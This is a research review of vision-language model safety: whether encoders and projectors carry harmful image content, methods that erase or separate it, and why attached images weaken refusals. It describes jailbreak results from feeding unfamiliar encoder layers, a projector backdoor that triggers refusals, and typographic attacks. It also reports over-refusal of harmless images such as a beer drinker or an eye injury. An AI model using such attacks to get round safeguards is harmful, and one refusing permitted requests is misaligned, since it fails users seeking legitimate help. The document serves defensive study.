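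A picture used to commit fraud or violate someone's privacy often contains no sign of either. A photograph of someone's front door looks the same whether the user wants to paint the door or find out who lives there. UnsafeBench has a category for deception, but annotators could assign an image to it only if they recognised the deception by sight.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, encountered this problem while building a dataset. They had a language model rewrite harmless captions around harmful concepts, generated an image from each new caption, and labelled the caption and the image separately. In 30.5% of the pairs, the caption was unsafe but the image was safe. For example, a caption about fraud can produce an ordinary office scene. The reverse occurred in 8.4%, as when a harmless caption about an operating room produces disturbing surgical images. The share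 of safe images is probably somewhat too high. Two automatic classifiers, one of them Q16, assigned those labels, and people agreed with 81% of the image labels in a check of 1,000 pairs.

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that moderates several images at once. The model did better on regulated goods and violence, where objects such as weapons provide concrete evidence, than on categories with less visible cues. When an office scene shows no sign of fraud, the encoder hasn't lost any information about it, because only the request or some other context can reveal the harm.

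### Images that differ in one harmful detail

An encoder might record most of a scene and still lose the detail that makes it dangerous. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar et al., 2025) tested for this with pairs of nearly identical images. Each pair consists of an unsafe image and a copy from which an editing model removed only the unsafe part, such as a weapon or blood. After automatic and human checks, 1,510 pairs remained.

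Helbling and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the LLaVA-1.5 CLIP encoder's representations of the two images in each pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The edited pairs were more similar on average than the closest safe and unsafe images in LlavaGuard, the dataset that supplied the originals. When asked to judge each image against a written safety policy, LLaVA-1.5 made more errors on the more similar pairs. The researchers conclude that the encoder distinguishes such images poorly and that its errors carry over to the language model.

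This is the best evidence here for a loss inside the encoder, but it does not show that the encoder erases the detail. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ by a vector of length 0.2, and a linear probe can use that difference if it points in a consistent direction. The more similar pairs may also contain smaller or more ambiguous edits, which would make them harder at every stage.

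The accuracy figures are a further reason for doubt. Seven of the eight models that Helbling and colleagues list were between 2.3 and 5.0 percentage points less accurate on the edited pairs than on LlavaGuard. The eighth, LLaVA-1.5, is the model whose encoder they measured, and its accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 67.1%.

A better test would be to train a probe on some pairs and see whether it could tell the safe image from the unsafe one in new pairs. Helbling and colleagues came close to this when they trained probes on several encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, which are both trained on images and captions. They used 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited images to the training data improved the probes' performance on other images from LlavaGuard, so a linear classifier could evidently make some use of the small differences between paired images.

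### Features from an unfamiliar layer

LLaVA-1.5's projector normally receives features from one fixed layer near the end of the encoder. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Unfair Alignment*, passed it the output of other layers instead, without retraining the model. If $e_\ell$ is the output of encoder layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{P}$ the projector, $e_T$ the text and $\mathcal{V}$ the rest of the model, the reply becomes

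$$\hat{y} = \mathcal{V}\big(\mathcal{P}(e_\ell),\, e_T\big)$$

The experiment combined 10 harmful written requests with 10 harmless photographs and used the classifier Llama Guard to evaluate the replies. It was repeated with Llama 3.2, a multimodal model from Meta. The table gives the average attack success rate for early, middle and late encoder layers.

| Layers passed on | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 |
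|---|---|---|
| Early | 50.0% | 13.7% |
| Middle | 46.6% | 0.4% |
| Late | 21.4% | 1.3% |

In one example, the picture was a city skyline and the text asked how to make a weapon. LLaVA-1.5 refused when given features from layer 24 and complied when given features from layers 9 and 15.

The photographs were harmless, so the encoder had no harmful content to omit, and the written request reached the backbone unchanged. A lack of safety information in the early layers therefore does not explain why they are less safe than the late layers. Bachu and colleagues propose that the projector and backbone were trained on features from one layer, so features from another are unfamiliar input, and the backbone's safety training does not extend to them. On this account, the late layers are safer only because their features resemble those used in training.

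This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it does not explain every result. Features from the middle layers should also be unfamiliar to Llama 3.2, yet the model almost never complied when given them, while features from one early layer produced a rate of 58%. Bachu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.2 is more robust because its developers gave it safety training with images, whereas LLaVA-1.5 has only the safety training of its language model. Feeding the projector random vectors of a similar size would be a useful control. If these also reduced refusals, unfamiliarity would be a likely cause, since random vectors have no visual content.

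### Written words in an image

A typographic image is a harder test of the encoder because the harm depends on reading. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, looked for the meaning of the written words in the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5. For each visual token $v_i$, they found the word in the backbone's vocabulary $W$ whose input vector $E_w$ was most similar:

$$w_i = \arg\max_{w \in W} \cos(v_i, E_w)$$

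The results form a 24-by-24 grid, with one word for each patch. For an image containing a harmful request, the grid included fragments such as "illegal", "method" and "organ". LLaVA-1.5 could not accurately transcribe the request when asked to, but the visual tokens seem to have carried its topic.

Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis with Llama 3.2. Its vocabulary was too large to display the words directly, so they had another language model summarise the nearest words. The summaries contained themes related to the image.

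The projector produces the visual tokens but cannot add information, so any information they contain about the words must already have been in the encoder's features. Because the method tests the encoder and projector together, a failure would not have shown which one was responsible.

However, the evidence is qualitative. With 576 positions and a vocabulary of many thousands of words, a few suggestive matches could arise by chance, and a language model asked for a summary may produce a theme for almost any list. A stronger study would count relevant words and compare the count with that for images of unrelated text. This study makes it unlikely that the encoder treats written requests as meaningless shapes, but it does not measure how much of a request the encoder preserves.

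### Encoders retrained to suppress harmful content

Some researchers have tried to remove harmful content from the encoder deliberately. Their goal, as Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues write it for ShieldCLIP, is

$$\mathcal{E}(\bar{x}) \approx \mathcal{E}_0\big(c(\bar{x})\big)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a harmful image or text, $c(\bar{x})$ is the same input with the harmful part removed, $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the original encoder and $\mathcal{E}$ is the retrained one. If the two sides were exactly equal, a picture of a bloody sink would have the same vector as a picture of a clean sink. That would be erasure in the strict sense.

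An earlier method, Safe-CLIP, pulled each harmful image towards one fixed harmless counterpart, which was sometimes a poor match. Its training data paired a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with one about a cake next to fruit. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, choose the harmless caption closest in meaning instead. For a harmful image $v^*$ with harmful caption $t^*$ and chosen harmless caption $\hat{t}$, one part of their training objective is to minimise

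$$\log\left(1 + e^{\cos(V(v^*),\,T_0(t^*)) \,-\, \cos(V(v^*),\,T_0(\hat{t}))}\right)$$

where $V$ is the image encoder in training and $T_0$ the original text encoder. The loss falls as the image vector moves away from the harmful caption and towards the harmless one. Other terms keep the vectors of harmless inputs close to their original positions.

ShieldCLIP adds separate labels for images and captions. If a caption describes fraud but its image shows only an office, training moves the caption's vector and preserves the image's vector. Labeling both harmful would distort how the encoder represents ordinary offices.

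Yousaf and colleagues found that retraining made CLIP less accurate at classifying images. Across 11 standard tests, without further training, average accuracy was 74.3% for the original CLIP, 52.2% for Safe-CLIP and 60.2% for SafeR-CLIP. A version they fine-tuned only on harmless data reached 67.3%, so some of the decline is unrelated to suppressing harm.

They then put each encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model and had LLaVA describe real unsafe images. The table shows the share of descriptions that a classifier judged unsafe.

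| Encoder | Nudity (NudeNet) | Sexual images from web links | Morally charged scenes (SMID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 56.4% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 66.8% | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Safe-CLIP | 31.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 25.4% | 27.6% | 7.7% |

This experiment reveals more about the original encoder than a probe can because it changes the encoder's output and measures the effect on the text. It shows that the backbone was using harmful content that CLIP had recorded. The second row is a control that shows how much fine-tuning changes the descriptions when it doesn't push harmful images towards harmless ones. For nudity, this fine-tuning accounts for about 9 of the 50 percentage points between CLIP and SafeR-CLIP. The result also resolves the earlier doubt about the patch vectors, at least for this kind of content.

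ShieldCLIP had a similar effect in a LLaVA model with a different backbone. The share of unsafe descriptions fell from 58.6% to 12.5% for nudity, from 32.4% to 6.2% for the web links and from 8.8% to 2.5% for SMID. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the researchers used different classifiers to judge the text.

Neither experiment measured refusal, so a lower share of unsafe descriptions does not mean that the model refuses more often. In the published examples, it confidently misdescribes the image as harmless instead of refusing. With the original encoder, LLaVA describes a sink full of red liquid that appears to be blood and suggests that someone has been injured. With ShieldCLIP, it describes a red and white sink filled with water, with a black spoon floating in it.

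### Where erasure puts the decision

A practical advantage of retraining the encoder is that a single change can affect every system that uses it, whether the system searches for, generates or describes images. Some false descriptions may be an acceptable tradeoff for a service that should never describe sexual images.

The false descriptions are a serious problem for a general assistant. The model needs to detect the blood in the photograph of the sink to help a user who asks whether to call a doctor, and to detect a handgun to help one who asks how to store it safely. The encoder can't distinguish these users from people who intend harm. If it omits the gun from its output, the backbone can neither refuse a harmful request because of the gun nor answer a legitimate one properly.

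Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues object to erasure for the related reason that it weakens a model's ability to distinguish safe from unsafe content. Their encoder, HySAC, instead keeps harmful content in a separate region of hyperbolic space, a curved space in which room grows rapidly with distance from the centre. Training places harmless captions closest to the centre, followed by harmless images, harmful captions and harmful images. An input's distance from the centre then indicates whether it is harmful, and a search system can move a harmful query inwards to find a related harmless result.

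The comparison used harmful images as queries to search a mixed collection of harmful and harmless captions. The table shows how often each encoder ranked the image's own harmful caption first, and how often it ranked the harmless counterpart first when the aim was a safe result. HySAC moved the query outwards for the first task and inwards for the second.

| Encoder | Finds the harmful caption | Finds the harmless counterpart |
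|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1% | 4.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| HySAC | 80.5% | 42.1% |

Safe-CLIP still found the harmful caption for almost a third of the images, so training aimed at removing harmful content had not fully erased it. HySAC did better on both tasks, which suggests that an encoder can preserve harmful content and still make it easy to avoid. As a classifier, HySAC detected 99.5% of the nude images in one test, and a classifier built on ordinary CLIP detected 97.3%. On a mixed set of harmful and harmless images, their accuracies were 78.9% and 76.9%. These differences are small because ordinary CLIP already encoded most of the distinction between harmful and harmless images.

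In a search system, an operator can choose which direction to move a query. A multimodal assistant would have to make that choice from the user's request, which is first combined with the image in the language backbone. The experiments with HySAC cover search and classification, and Yousaf and colleagues consider such hyperbolic encoders incompatible with current downstream applications, so it is unknown whether a language backbone would make better decisions about harmful requests if its encoder separated harmful content in this way.

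## What survives the projector and what the language model can read

Even if the vision encoder captures the presence of a handgun, the projector can discard that information or pass it on in a form the language model can't use. Safety training on the language model can't recover discarded information, but it could teach the model to respond to information in an unfamiliar form.

### How much detail the projector discards

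*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors before and after the projector in three models. LLaVA's projector converts each of 576 vectors separately into a longer one, so it has room to keep all the information. Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring patches, which leaves 144 visual tokens, and Idefics2 compresses the whole image into 64 tokens.

Their first measure concerns which images resemble one another. For an image $x$, it takes the $k$ most similar images according to the encoder and the $k$ most similar according to the projector's output, and calculates the share that appears in both sets:

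$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

On three collections of everyday pictures, the overlap was around half for LLaVA and Idefics2 and only about a tenth for Qwen2.5-VL.

A low overlap doesn't always mean that information is missing. If a projector only multiplied one entry of every vector by ten, many images would get new neighbours, but dividing that entry by ten would restore the original vectors exactly. Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether the neighbours became less useful. They searched a collection of bird photographs for the five nearest neighbours of a given photograph, and recorded how often at least one showed the same species.

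| Model | Neighbour overlap, bird photographs | Same species found, before projector | Same species found, after projector | Reconstruction error, COCO images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 21.8% | 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 30.8% | 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 11.7% | 26.4% | 1.069 |

Qwen2.5-VL had by far the lowest overlap, but its search results improved. Its projector cannot have added information about the birds, so it must have made existing information easier to use. The results for LLaVA and Idefics2 got worse, which could mean that their projectors lost some detail or made it harder to find by comparing distances.

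The last column comes from a more direct test, in which Li and colleagues trained a network to rebuild the encoder's original vectors from the visual tokens and measured the squared error. They had rescaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation, so a network that always guessed the average vector would score about 1. LLaVA's 0.087 means that more than 90% of the variation was recoverable, so by this measure its projector loses little of what CLIP records.

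A low reconstruction error is good evidence that information survived the projector, but a high error is poor evidence of loss because the reconstruction network may be at fault. Qwen2.5-VL's error was 1.069 on all five datasets, slightly worse than guessing the average, so its reconstruction network may have failed to learn. The type of network also affects the error. On LLaVA's visual tokens, a simple network left an error of 0.056 on one test set, while a larger transformer left 0.231. Li and colleagues had to use transformers for the other two models because those models' projectors change the number of vectors. They acknowledge that they cannot tell a loss in the projector from a weakness of the reconstruction network.

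Reconstruction errors were somewhat related to mistakes in the models' answers. LLaVA's captions scored 74.0 on a standard quality measure for the quarter of COCO images with the highest error and 87.0 for the quarter with the lowest. For Idefics2 the scores were 40.8 and 66.1, while Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation. Li and colleagues also used photographs taken by blind people, with a mark around the region containing the answer. LLaVA answered less accurately when the error was high inside that region, but slightly more accurately when it was high elsewhere. For one photograph, a user asks for the fifth number on an object. The number is 8, but LLaVA answers 18, and some patches showing the 8 are among the ten with the highest error.

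This pattern fits a projector that sometimes blurs the detail a question depends on. However, the correlations are weak (for LLaVA's captions, −0.08 across individual images), and small or cluttered text could be hard to reconstruct and hard to read without one causing the other. No one tested whether restoring the missing detail improved the answer.

### Does harmful content get through?

*Lost in Embeddings* does not test harmful images or refusals, and the projector could preserve information about hazards better or worse than it preserves a bird's species. A direct test would train the same probe to detect weapons, blood or hateful symbols before and after the projector and compare the scores.

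*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well information about ordinary objects survives the projector in LLaVA-13B. Linear probes classified 71.97% of ImageNet photographs correctly from the encoder's output and 70.83% from the projector's output. The loss was even smaller on two easier datasets. ImageNet has a thousand categories, so a projector that preserves them this well is unlikely to erase the difference between a handgun and a hairdryer. It could still lose a small tattoo or the label on a bottle, because classifying the main object in a photograph does not depend on such details.

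Jing and colleagues also found that the projector does little to make images resemble text. The cosine similarity between a projected image and the input vectors of its caption was between 0.03 and 0.06, close to the 0 of unrelated directions. So in the same model family, the content survived almost intact but in a format quite unlike that of words. *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found that projection lowers the entropy of image features, a measure of how evenly they vary across directions. Its explanation is that the projector removes redundant information, but entropy alone doesn't show whether useful information was lost too.

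The best evidence on harmful content comes from the retrained encoders. Suppressing such content in the encoder changed LLaVA's descriptions, so the content must normally pass through the projector.

The projector can also influence refusal directly. *ProjLens* (2026) examines backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger in the input. After only LLaVA-1.5's projector was fine-tuned, images with a certain kind of visual noise made the model refuse ordinary questions 91.8% of the time. The backbone had not changed, so visual tokens can make it refuse even when the question is ordinary. However, the noise was an artificial signal with no harmful content.

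### The same content as text and as an image

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that the main fault is one of format. They collected 10,631 images of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives and insulting gestures from one dataset and 9,900 bloody or pornographic images from another. LLaVA-NeXT, a multimodal model, captioned each one, giving 20,531 image-caption pairs. They then asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. Another language model, LLaMA-2-7B, judged whether the replies were toxic. The table gives the defence success rate, the share of inputs for which the model avoided a toxic reply.

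| Content | LLaVA-1.6, caption | LLaVA-1.6, image | InstructBLIP, caption | InstructBLIP, image | Qwen-VL-Chat, caption | Qwen-VL-Chat, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 26.8% | 1.1% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 70.6% | 4.2% |
| Blood | 11.7% | 0.6% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 33.9% | 1.5% |
| Insulting gesture | 43.0% | 0.8% | 30.2% | 0.6% | 76.3% | 5.2% |
| Alcohol | 32.0% | 0.3% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 5.5% |
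| Cigarette | 22.8% | 0.2% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 82.8% | 4.4% |
| Gun | 51.9% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 0.8% | 86.9% | 5.7% |
| Knife | 43.1% | 1.2% | 30.6% | 0.2% | 88.7% | 5.4% |

The three models' underlying language models had similar rates for the captions. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 52.5% on guns, and LLaVA-1.6, which is built on it, scored 51.9%. Visual training therefore preserved the refusal of text but did not extend it to pictures.

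The gap is too large and consistent to be an accident, but the task makes it hard to tell which column is better. A person who uploads a photograph of a kitchen knife and asks for a description has done nothing wrong. If declining such a request is an over-refusal, Qwen-VL-Chat's 88.7% for captions about knives is the more worrying figure. The models were also trained on many examples of image description, and may have learned to describe any image they are given. Testing them with requests to use the pictured object for harm would distinguish that habit from a failure to refuse.

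The projector has not erased these objects. LLaVA-1.6 describes one photograph as a black revolver on a worn wooden surface and suggests a calibre for the bullets around it. The captions came from LLaVA-NeXT, a model in the same family. So a model can describe an image in words that a closely related model will often refuse to discuss. The backbone can use enough of the image to describe the gun, so if the format is the problem, it must be unusable specifically by whatever produces the refusal.

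### Finding the layers where an apology emerges

To locate that mechanism, Xu and colleagues selected harmful captions that the models had refused. They applied the logit lens to the final token after each layer $j$, which gives every word $x$ a probability $P_j$, and calculated how much that probability had grown since the previous layer:

$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x \mid t, s)}{P_{j-1}(x \mid t, s)}$$

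Here $t$ is the caption and $s$ is the instruction. The algorithm moves up through the backbone and stops at the first layer where an apology word such as "sorry" has the largest $D_j$ in the vocabulary. The researchers treat this as the layer that activates the safety mechanism. In each model, these layers fell within a limited range across captions.

The calculation has a weakness because it measures relative growth. A word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores higher than a word that rises from 10% to 50%, even though the first word remains extremely unlikely. The researchers also added a prompt that told the models to reply "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input was toxic. The layers they identified may therefore be partly where a model follows that instruction, and an ordinary refusal might form elsewhere.

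Two other results support the location. GPT-4o marked the harmful words in each caption, and the final token's attention to those words peaked in roughly the same layers. When the researchers blocked attention to those words, five layers at a time, refusals fell most when the blocked layers were the ones the algorithm had identified. This intervention doesn't rely on the logit lens, and it is good evidence that harmful words in text influence refusal in those layers.

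Xu and colleagues next averaged the hidden states of each image and of its caption and compared the two averages. In the layers they had located, the cosine similarity was well below the similarity that a separate CLIP model assigned to the same pairs. The researchers conclude that visual training has not aligned images with text closely enough for the safety mechanism to recognise the images.

That comparison is weak because cosine similarities from different networks have no common scale. A value of 0.3 may be high in one network and low in another. It would have been more informative to compare each image with its matching caption and with unrelated captions inside the same backbone. If the matching caption were reliably closer, the layer would contain usable information about the image's content even if overall similarity were low.

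### Adding the caption to the visual tokens

The study's main intervention moves the visual tokens towards text by force. At layer $j$, it adds the average hidden state of the caption's $m$ tokens to every visual token:

$$\tilde{v}_i^{(j)} = v_i^{(j)} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} t_k^{(j)}$$

Xu and colleagues did this in blocks of five layers. It raised the defence success rate on harmful images in all three models, and the increase was largest in the layers the algorithm located. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the best result was roughly 20%, compared with an average of about 75% for captions.

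The experiment shows that these layers can produce refusals when harmful content reaches the image positions in the format of text. It gives less evidence about why they don't refuse for an ordinary image. The caption's hidden states carry the harmful content themselves, so adding them would help even if the projector had erased the gun completely. Adding the hidden states of a harmless caption, or a random vector of the same length, would show how much of the effect depends on the content. The models' detailed descriptions make erasure implausible here, but the intervention itself does not rule it out.

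### Training the model on captions' hidden states

If the format is the problem, training could correct it. Xu and colleagues' method, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), uses LLaVA-1.5's training data but adds two texts for each image: a caption $C$ written by LLaVA-1.5-13B, and a related text $R$ that a search model retrieves from a collection of 1.16 million. The model receives $R$, the image and the instruction in that order, so the visual tokens can attend to $R$.

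Training then compares averaged hidden states at every layer, with $I_j$ for the image:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[-\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\big(1 + e^{-(\cos(I_j,C_j) - \cos(R_j,C_j))}\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards similarity between the image and its own caption. The second penalises the model when the caption is more similar to the retrieved text than to the image, which discourages it from just copying the retrieved text. The full loss adds these two terms to the usual loss for predicting the answer.

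With Mistral-7B as its backbone, the TGA model had an average refusal rate of 21.2% across the seven kinds of harmful image. LLaVA-1.6, with the same language model, averaged 0.9%, and Mistral itself averaged 33.8% on the captions. TGA thus reached a little under two thirds of the text rate without any training on refusing images. The improvement was smallest for blood (9.5%) and largest for guns (30.8%). When Xu and colleagues gave a language model extra safety training in text and then added vision in the usual way, it averaged only 7.8% across these images, so extra safety training in text evidently does little by itself to make a model refuse harmful images.

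The model may be refusing in response to the retrieved text rather than the image. The collection includes about 5,000 harmful texts generated for it, so a harmful image may retrieve a sentence that names the harm. However, Xu and colleagues report that retrieved text helped LLaVA-1.5 only a little, and that a TGA model without retrieval still refused more than LLaVA-1.5 did. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from the alignment.

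TGA may also refuse requests it should answer. In published examples, it is asked only to describe an image, and it declines when the image shows a man drinking beer, a hand holding a cigarette, or a man with a severe eye injury. Someone might upload a picture of such an injury to get help. TGA did about as well as LLaVA-1.5 or better on most general tests, so it does not refuse everything. But those tests contain few harmless questions about guns, alcohol or wounds, and Xu and colleagues report no refusal rate for such questions.

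Other comparisons are closer to the harms that matter. On FigStep's typographic images, TGA's defence success rate was 17.4%, against 0.6% for LLaVA-1.5. On a benchmark of joint hazards, 30.8% of TGA's replies were safe, against 21.6% for LLaVA-1.5. The results for role-play attacks are doubtful, because the figures for all seven models are identical to those in a separate comparison with an image filter. That filter's 40.2% is the score of a single filter, though Xu and colleagues call it an upper bound on performance. Classifiers built on CLIP have detected a far higher share of some kinds of harmful image.

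### Reducing the modality gap at the projector

In many multimodal models, visual tokens and text tokens occupy separate regions of the backbone's input space, which is known as the modality gap. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with a larger gap behave less safely. Across a handful of models, the correlation between the gap and the share of unsafe replies was 0.71 after full training. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

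Their experiment is stronger evidence, and is the nearest thing to a safety test of the projector. During the first round of training, when only the projector changes, their method ReGap adds a penalty for the average squared distance between the $m$ visual tokens $v_a$ and the $n$ caption tokens $t_b$:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert v_a - t_b \rVert^2$$

This penalty alone would be smallest if every visual token equalled the average caption token, which would erase the picture's spatial detail. The normal captioning loss counteracts that. The next table gives the share of unsafe replies from LLaVA-1.5 with and without ReGap.

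| Test | Ordinary training | ReGap |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text with a related photograph (HADES) | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| Harmful text with a generated image (HADES) | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Harm in a generated image (MM-SafetyBench) | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| Harm in a typographic image (MM-SafetyBench) | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| Request written in the image (FigStep) | 59.0% | 58.8% |

The largest improvement occurred where the text already contained the harm. The backbone refused those requests more often when it received the text alone (26.1% unsafe), and bringing the visual tokens closer to text seems to have reduced the disturbance an image causes. The method made almost no difference on FigStep, where the model has to get the request from the picture. Another model, ShareGPT4V, improved on FigStep from 46.9% to 35.1%, so the method may sometimes help a backbone respond to visual content too.

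ReGap might also have worked partly by reducing the visual detail that reaches the language model. LLaVA's accuracy at answering questions about text in images fell from 58.2% to 55.6%, and its average over ten general tests fell from 49.6% to 48.5%. These small declines are what one would expect if the penalty removed a little visual detail. Probing ReGap's visual tokens for harmful content would help distinguish better alignment from a loss of visual detail.

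### Why similarity is a poor measure of understanding

Both studies treat similarity between visual and text vectors as a sign that the backbone can interpret an image. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) tested that assumption by replacing every visual token with random noise of the same length. Accuracy on questions about images fell by 38 to 50 percentage points in all 13 models. Four standard similarity scores still failed to distinguish the noise reliably from the real images, and by three of them the noise tended to be more similar to text than the images were.

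This happens because visual and text tokens pass through the same weights. The feed-forward part of each layer amplifies certain directions whatever its input, so both kinds of token drift towards those directions as they pass through the backbone. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the two strongest directions that visual and text tokens share, instead of using only one. They use $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ to measure how closely the tokens agree along each direction. Noise lowers $\sigma_2$ but leaves $\sigma_1$ high. When the researchers gradually corrupted the visual tokens, the difference $\sigma_1 - \sigma_2$ tracked accuracy better than the standard scores did.

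Yang and colleagues used one of the four scores to measure the modality gap in their correlation, which makes that correlation even less convincing. Xu and colleagues' cosine similarity is not one of the four, but it also compares tokens that have passed through shared weights. The changes in refusal that both teams produced by training don't depend on any similarity score, so they are unaffected.

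### When visual tokens resemble language features

A more specific approach is to look for the individual features that a backbone uses to represent text. Venhoff and colleagues left their language model, Gemma-2-2b, unchanged, so they could use existing sparse autoencoders trained on its text states. At each of the 26 layers, they tried to rebuild the visual tokens from the autoencoders' features, and had GPT-4o check whether descriptions of the most active features matched the picture. Both measures settled at around layer 18. If a model's refusal depends on earlier layers, this delay would explain how it can describe a gun fluently without refusing.

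*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that visual tokens begin in a form foreign to language. It compares each visual token with the hidden states that several layers of the backbone produce for words in about three million captions. GPT-5 then judges whether the closest words fit that part of the picture. Across 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of visual tokens had a fitting match. Comparing the tokens with the backbone's input word vectors, as Ren and colleagues did for typographic images, gave 32%, and the logit lens gave 24%. When an image contained written words, the closest matches in one model were those exact words.

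The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input most resemble text from the middle of the backbone, often layers 8 to 16, and change little as they move through it. A visual token at layer 2 may therefore already represent "gun" in the format that text has at layer 12. An autoencoder for layer 2 would not detect it, and an early layer that responds to dangerous words might also miss it. Venhoff and colleagues found agreement at later layers than Krojer and colleagues did, but they used a small model with a single linear layer as its projector. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether a visual token that matches fitting text affects the model's answers.

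Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of timing in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They gave three models the same task in text and in pictures, such as counting the bananas in a list or in an image. The components that process the question and produce the answer were largely interchangeable between the two versions, but those that process the list or the image were not. The researchers then copied visual tokens' hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue from there. On average, this closed about a third of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. The visual information was already present, but some of it became usable too late for the positions that use it.

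*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) examines images altered to push a model towards a particular concept. It reports that the alteration was visible at the projector's output whether or not the images succeeded. The outcomes diverged only in layers 15 to 18 of a 28-layer backbone. The shift at the projector was somewhat larger for the successful images, so the backbone may not explain all of the difference.

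These findings don't yet establish that refusal acts too early for pictures. Xu and colleagues located apology layers in three models, and Venhoff and colleagues located the arrival of language features in a fourth. Both depths would have to be measured in the same model to show that one precedes the other. A better test would use Nikankin and colleagues' intervention to copy the later states of a harmful image back to the layers before refusal. This would add no caption or other new information, so any increase in refusals could be attributed to the timing and format of what the model had already extracted from the picture. Repeating the test on harmless pictures of knives and wounds would show whether the model had become safer or just refused more often.

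## Whether an added image hides the harm or blocks the refusal

Some models answer an explicitly harmful text request far more often when the user attaches a harmless image. A mismatch between visual and text formats could explain why a harmful image fails to trigger a refusal, but it does not explain this effect, because the backbone receives the whole harmful request as ordinary text.

Researchers have looked for the cause in the hidden state at the final token. For a request $T$ and an image $I$, the activation shift is

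$$\Delta h = h(I,T) - h(T)$$

There are two rival accounts of what this shift does. On the *hidden-harm* account, it keeps the backbone from detecting that a request is harmful, so the backbone does not refuse. On the *blocked-refusal* account, the backbone still detects the harm, but the shift keeps that detection from producing a refusal.

### Inputs with images occupy a separate region

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models built from CLIP and Vicuna on 1,110 malicious written requests from VLSafe, a dataset that pairs each request with a harmless picture the model does not need. Each model received every request in five forms. Llama-3.1-8B judged the replies, and the table shows the share it rated unsafe.

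| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Request and caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request and blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and noisy picture | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Request and original picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |

A blank image had nearly the same effect as the original picture, and a larger effect in the 13B model, so the picture's content mattered little here.

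The researchers then mapped the final token's hidden states after the last layer with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Inputs with an image of any kind fell in one region and text-only inputs in another. Liu and colleagues propose that the backbone learned to refuse in the text region and that this training does not carry over to the image region.

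The map alone is weak evidence for that. A model has to represent the presence of an image somehow, and the hidden states for harmless requests with images presumably leave the text region too. The map also doesn't show whether the image hides the harm or blocks the refusal, because a hidden state could leave that region by losing either the sign of harm or whatever turns that sign into a refusal.

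Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), tests the idea by undoing the shift. It estimates the shift from an image $I'$ that carries no meaning, and subtracts it:

$$h^{*} = h(I,T) - \alpha\,\big[h(I',T) - h(T)\big]$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the shift to remove. (A later equation in the paper has the opposite sign, but the derivation and the stated aim both require the sign used here.) Removing a separate shift for each request cut the share of unsafe replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 61.5% to 3.2%, and using a single direction for all requests cut it to 5.4%. If the user's own image is blank and $\alpha$ is 1, the formula returns the text-only state, so it is unsurprising that the model recovers its text-only behaviour.

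The result also needs a random control. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) ran one for a very similar shift in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They selected prompts that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused as text and paired them with images from jailbreak benchmarks. The model then refused 15.9% of 63 test prompts. Subtracting the average shift caused by harmless images at layer 16 alone raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%. They repeated the test at three layers in each of five models, and subtracting the image shift worked clearly better than subtracting the random vector in 13 of the 15 cases.

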